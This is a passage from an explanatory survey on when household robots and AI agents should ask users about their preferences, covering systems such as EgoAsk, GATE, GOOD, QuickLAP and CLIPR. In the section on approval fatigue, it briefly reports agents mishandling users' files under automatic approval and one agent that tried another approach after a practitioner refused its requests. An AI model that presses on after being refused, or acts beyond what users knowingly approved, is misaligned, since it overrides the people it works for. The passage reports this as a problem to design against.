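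Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. It satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had no examples of, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many. It also beat a system that always asked by about six points. But REVOIR had descriptions of other users to learn from, so these results don't show that asking less works better. Without those descriptions, it roughly matched the system that always asked, with an eleventh as many questions.

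When users could correct a wrong answer to a factual question, REVOIR asked less beforehand and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. This supports having a robot put the cereal somewhere sensible and let the family object, as long as they are likely to notice. More reasoning didn't teach ordinary models to judge whether to ask first or rely on a correction. At higher reasoning settings, they mostly used the extra effort to compose an answer and asked very little.

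*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to medical diagnosis, flight booking, online shopping and the game 20 Questions. The rule did at least as well as confidence thresholds hand-tuned for each task, beating them by up to 1.36 utility points when asking a question carried a high penalty. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses the same idea to grade agents. A program calculates how much worse a plan could turn out if a particular fact stayed hidden, and the test includes control cases where the fact makes no difference to the plan.

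All of this requires a weight for how bad an interruption is compared with a mistake. REVOIR lets users set this weight, but a family may not know whether ten interruptions are as bad as one misplaced box, and the weight will be higher when someone is holding a hot pan.

### The questions left for the user

Before pricing its questions, a robot can discard most of them. Some possible questions about a box of cereal are:

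| Possible question | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Is the box already open? | Look at it |
| Should it be kept dry? | Use general knowledge |
| Does it go with the oats? | Use last week's answer that all breakfast food goes together |
| Do you like this brand? | Drop the question, since the box goes in the same place either way |
| Does it go in the cupboard or the pantry? | Ask, if nothing else settles it |

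Hu and colleagues wrote much of this filter into the instructions for EgoAsk, their smart-glasses system. When the wearer handles a cup, EgoAsk finds its record of that particular cup, then looks up tasks in which a robot might use the cup later, such as bringing someone a drink or putting the cup away. For each task, GPT-5 lists personal information that could affect the robot's choices, such as who owns the cup and whether guests may use it.

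GPT-5 must invent two possible answers for each item on the list and explain how the robot would act differently under each. It drops the item if the robot would act the same either way, or if general knowledge or observation already supplies the answer. Another check removes anything the user has already answered and postpones anything she recently skipped or declined. If an earlier answer covers only part of what the robot needs, the rest stays on the list.

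The filter can fail when it relies on general knowledge. If the model assumes that cereal goes in the cupboard in every home, the filter will remove the question that a family with a pantry needs to be asked. The test with two invented answers offers some protection because it makes the model consider what would happen if this household were different.

EgoAsk also chooses when to ask. It uses the last four seconds of video to infer what the wearer is doing. It then gives each remaining item two scores from 0 to 2, one for how closely it relates to that activity and one for how useful it is in later tasks, and multiplies them. It asks about the item with the highest product, or waits if every product is zero. If someone is drinking from a cup, it might ask what they usually drink from it, since the question is easy to answer then and the answer helps the robot choose a cup later.

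The product leaves out how likely the robot is to guess correctly, how often it will use the answer, and how much the interruption burdens the user, so it doesn't measure the value of information. Hu and colleagues describe the scores as design choices and don't present them as calibrated estimates of benefit.

### What people thought of being asked

Hu and colleagues had 18 people tidy objects in a laboratory furnished like a home. Each person did this three times, with five objects each time. In one round they decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked its questions after they had finished, and in another EgoAsk asked while they tidied. These are the average ratings, where higher numbers mean more of a burden:

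| Burden, from 1 to 7 | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Tracking what the robot still lacked | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling how they had handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Overall workload didn't differ significantly. But when the robot asked questions, whether during the tidying or afterwards, people spent less effort working out what it didn't know. This benefit therefore came from the robot taking the initiative rather than from its timing. One participant hadn't thought to explain which drinks went in which cups until the robot asked.

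Asking during the task made it easier for participants to remember what they had done with each object. When the questions came afterwards, one participant had to walk back to the table to look. The evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive is weaker, because the difference across the three rounds wasn't statistically significant. Some participants still complained, including one who had already moved on to other objects while the system was asking about the first.

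Eleven of the 18 people ranked EgoAsk first, five preferred to be asked questions afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves what to teach. Some who liked EgoAsk best still noticed the interruptions, but thought they were worth it because they didn't have to remember anything later. One person wanted immediate questions only about things without a fixed place. A robot could do this by asking about a new jar while someone is holding it and saving its other questions for the end.

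These preferences come from a single session with people aged 19 to 33, and the interview was short, covering only five objects. EgoAsk could ask up to three questions about each object, or up to 105 in a kitchen with 35 objects. The study also didn't measure whether the robot learned the right things. Participants said it was easy to give accurate information, but that doesn't show the information was accurate.

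### Four ways to ask

The form of a question affects how much work the user has to do and how much the robot can learn.

| Form | User's effort | Information gained | Risk of careless assent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming one proposal: "Shall I put it in the cupboard?" | One word | A lot if the answer is "yes", little if it is "no" and there are many other places | High |
| Choosing: "Cupboard, pantry or counter?" | Comparing the options | Which listed place she prefers | Lower, though she may pick the first acceptable one |
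| Open: "How do you like your food arranged?" | Thinking and explaining | Possibly a rule for many objects | Low, but the answer may be vague |
| Acting and accepting correction | Noticing and fixing mistakes | The right place for this object, often without the reason | High, if the robot treats silence as approval |

Suppose there are four equally likely places for a jar. The robot needs one answer if the user chooses from a list, but an average of 2.25 yes-or-no answers if it proposes one place at a time. A single proposal is more efficient when the robot already has a good guess. STARS usually had one in the kitchen, so most of the answers it needed were "yes".

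*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these forms in an early study of a method called GATE. Each of the 388 participants had up to five minutes to convey their preferences about online articles, acceptable email addresses, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some wrote a paragraph and some labeled existing examples. Others answered yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, answered open questions from it, or judged examples it generated. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions about new cases.

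Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs for all three subjects, although the test about stealing bread was too small to establish a difference. People also generally found answering them less mentally demanding than writing. Open questions did especially well for articles, where they beat having people label existing examples. Across all three forms of questioning, GPT-4's interviews beat written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons of final predictions.

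The study also shows that a clear answer can be wrong. One person wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu. GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written descriptions of email preferences than with no information, though Li and colleagues say this may be noise. Someone who tells a robot that all glasses go in the cupboard may similarly have forgotten the wine glasses on the sideboard. Asking about a particular glass could reveal the exception.

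### Keeping several goals open

An open conversation needn't end with one fixed interpretation, because goals can grow and change as people talk. No designer could list all such goals in advance, and *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to include them. In the paper's example, a shopper begins with "buy cake ingredients", then wants a vanilla cake for twelve, then adds that it can't contain dairy.

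The GOOD system has a language model propose possible sets of goals, remove those that no longer fit and rank the rest. In the more explicit version, the model compares the sets in pairs and picks the likelier one given the conversation. GOOD then estimates each set's chance of winning from its wins and losses. A set with six points for wins and two for losses would get 6 / (6 + 2), or 75%. GOOD treats each estimate as a probability distribution, as Bayesian methods do, so it also measures how uncertain the estimate is. It can act on a well-supported set while it keeps talking with the user about the others.

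Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions, with answer options in place of goals. When the right option was among 20 candidates, comparing pairs identified it every time, and asking a model directly did so 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, every method scored between 27% and 37%. Better ranking can't help if the right goal isn't among the candidates, so for a robot with an incomplete list of places, asking "somewhere else?" may be more useful than comparing the listed places more carefully.

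In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat systems that kept the conversation or a summary of it without listing goals. The best version varied, and the advantage was smaller for groceries, where many different baskets were acceptable. Language models simulated the users and did most of the scoring.

### Learning from a nudge and a remark

Correcting a robot shows it what to do in one case, but the reason may be unclear. If a user pushes the robot's arm away from the toaster, she may want it to avoid the toaster, go more slowly or stay nearer the sink. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the physical correction with whatever the user says at the time.

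Their system gives a weight to each feature that might matter, such as distance from an obstacle. A language model uses the remark to decide which features the person means, how much their weights should change, and how confident it is. The update for one feature is:

change in weight = (*v* × *c* + *m*) / (*p* × *v* + 1)

Here *c* is the change that the physical correction suggests, *m* is the change that the remark suggests, and *v* is the uncertainty about the remark. *p* sets how strongly the robot keeps the old weight, and it is high for features the person didn't mention. Suppose *c* is 0.4, *m* is 1 and *p* is 1. After a clear remark like "stay away from the toaster", *v* might be 0.25, and the weight changes by 0.88, which is close to *m*. After "careful!", *v* might be 4, and the weight changes by 0.52, which is closer to *c*.

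In one simulated driving test, the average error in the learned weights fell from 0.59 with physical corrections alone to 0.08 with QuickLAP, which combines corrections with remarks. In simulations with a robot arm, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04, but the remark alone did just as well. Fifteen non-experts also used a steering wheel and speech to correct a simulated car. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't match any of the system's features, but QuickLAP still had significantly lower error than either the corrections or the remarks alone.

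Participants found QuickLAP easier to understand than learning from physical corrections alone and ranked it higher, but they didn't find it significantly easier to use. The researchers had shown them the behavior to teach, so the study tests whether people can convey a known goal, not whether they can work out what they want.

A robot can sometimes infer a user's reason without being told. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that looks for changes in behavior that the instruction doesn't explain. If someone takes a different route to throw away a can when there is a laptop on the table, a language model might suggest that the person wants to keep cans away from electronics. The robot asks the person only when none of the suggested explanations stands out.

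### When "yes" means very little

Software agents already ask for approval very often, and many users have stopped reading the requests. Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Some users had chosen automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

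Designers could easily mistake repeated approval for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about commercial agents, whose reliance on user approval makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much permission.

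A robot should treat a habitual "yes" as weak evidence. Suppose it is 60% sure that the cupboard is the right place, the only other option is the pantry, and the user approves half of its proposals without thinking. If the robot proposes the cupboard, she will say "yes" 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), and the cupboard will be right in only 75% of those cases. If a wrong choice has a loss of 10, asking reduces the expected loss from 4 to 2, so the question is still worth its cost of 1. But if she approves more than three-quarters of proposals without thinking, the question costs more than it saves.

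Nobody has measured this rate for household robots. A question about one's own cereal is easier to understand than a permission prompt, which is often technical. But a robot that asks about 35 objects in a row could create the same habit. STARS and KnowNo both depend on users considering each question.

Asking fewer and better questions should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves the user essentially guessing. "Throw out the teapot with the cracked spout?" at least tells her what is at stake. A question that offers a choice, such as "Cupboard or pantry?", also prevents an automatic "yes".

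A robot can also ask fewer questions by having the user approve a whole plan. It could show that it intends to put all the breakfast food in the pantry and all the cans in the cupboard, and let the user change either. But one careless "yes" then approves everything. Approvals of limited scope are a compromise. In *Options, Not Clicks*, people granted such permissions 46.3% of the time with a system that suggested them, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. A robot could similarly offer "just this box" or "all cereal from now on".

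When a user rejects the cupboard a robot proposes, the robot should find out what she objects to before it proposes another. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent then tried another approach.

### Turning answers into rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) introduces CLIPR, a system that turns a short conversation into written rules. It first looks at sample tasks to see where the options differ in ways the user hasn't addressed. For drinks, it might ask about temperature, sweetness and caffeine. It stops asking when the language model judges that it has enough information or when it reaches a question limit, then writes rules such as "always serve drinks cold".

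CLIPR applies the rules without asking the user again unless its accuracy drops unexpectedly, which in most of the experiments meant falling more than 1.5 standard deviations below its running average. For example, if its accuracy had averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 6 points, a batch below 71% would trigger a review. The language model then decides whether the rules are at fault and whether to ask the user. CLIPR accepts a revised rule only if it does at least as well on the decisions already made under the current rules.

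Hyk and Saisubramanian tested it with simulated users on adapted versions of AmbiK, Housekeep and a set of requests to fetch objects. These scores are averages over four language models:

| Method | AmbiK | Housekeep | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| TidyBot's summary of examples | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| GATE's conversation, kept as a transcript | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
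| CLIPR's rules | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |

Written rules seem more useful to a model than the conversation they came from, although CLIPR could also ask further questions after making mistakes. CLIPR used up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER, a method that keeps learning from users' edits. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of familiar kitchen situations, compared with 69.5% for GATE. The gap was only two percentage points in unfamiliar situations. Participants also rated CLIPR as requiring less effort, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences.

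Hyk and Saisubramanian also had a simulated user give misleading answers to CLIPR's later questions. CLIPR accepted only eight of the 33 revisions that followed, and checking them against past decisions improved accuracy by 2 to 11 points.

But CLIPR needs feedback on whether each decision was right, and in the simulations an answer key provided it. In a home, somebody would have to accept or correct every placement. That could take more of the user's attention than CLIPR saves by asking fewer questions. If the robot counts silence as acceptance, its accuracy may also appear steady even when it puts the crackers in the wrong cupboard.

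### When to ask again

A user's correct answer can go out of date. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that a family moves its cereal. The chance that the robot's record is out of date is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, after five months and 11.4% after six. If misplacing the cereal is ten times as bad for the family as answering a question, the robot should ask once this chance passes 10%, which happens in the sixth month. It should look in the pantry first, though, because that might make the question unnecessary.

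Certain events are better reasons to ask again than the passage of time. The record may be wrong if someone moves a box soon after the robot puts it away, a new flatmate arrives, or the family buys another cabinet. The robot should also recheck early any answers that the user gave reluctantly.

CLIPR's safeguard would cause trouble here because it assumes that preferences stay the same. Suppose its current rule correctly put ten boxes of cereal in the cupboard, and the family has since moved two to the pantry. The old rule fits ten of the twelve cases and a new rule fits only two, so CLIPR would reject the new rule even if the family had explained the change. A robot needs to ask whether the user is correcting an old mistake or has changed her mind. If she has changed her mind, the earlier placements should no longer count against the new rule.

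EgoAsk stores each statement with its source and date and keeps qualifications such as "only" and "today", so "leave it on the counter today" shouldn't become a permanent rule. When the user explicitly corrects a stored statement, EgoAsk replaces it. But one participant complained that the system replied "Okay, I've remembered it" without specifying what it had remembered. Hu and colleagues recommend that a robot confirm the object, the fact and any conditions, and let the user undo a mistake immediately.

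They also argue that users should be able to inspect, change and delete what a robot has stored, and that an answer shouldn't count as permanent permission. For example, an owner who once let the robot throw out a cracked teapot hasn't agreed to let it throw out the next one.
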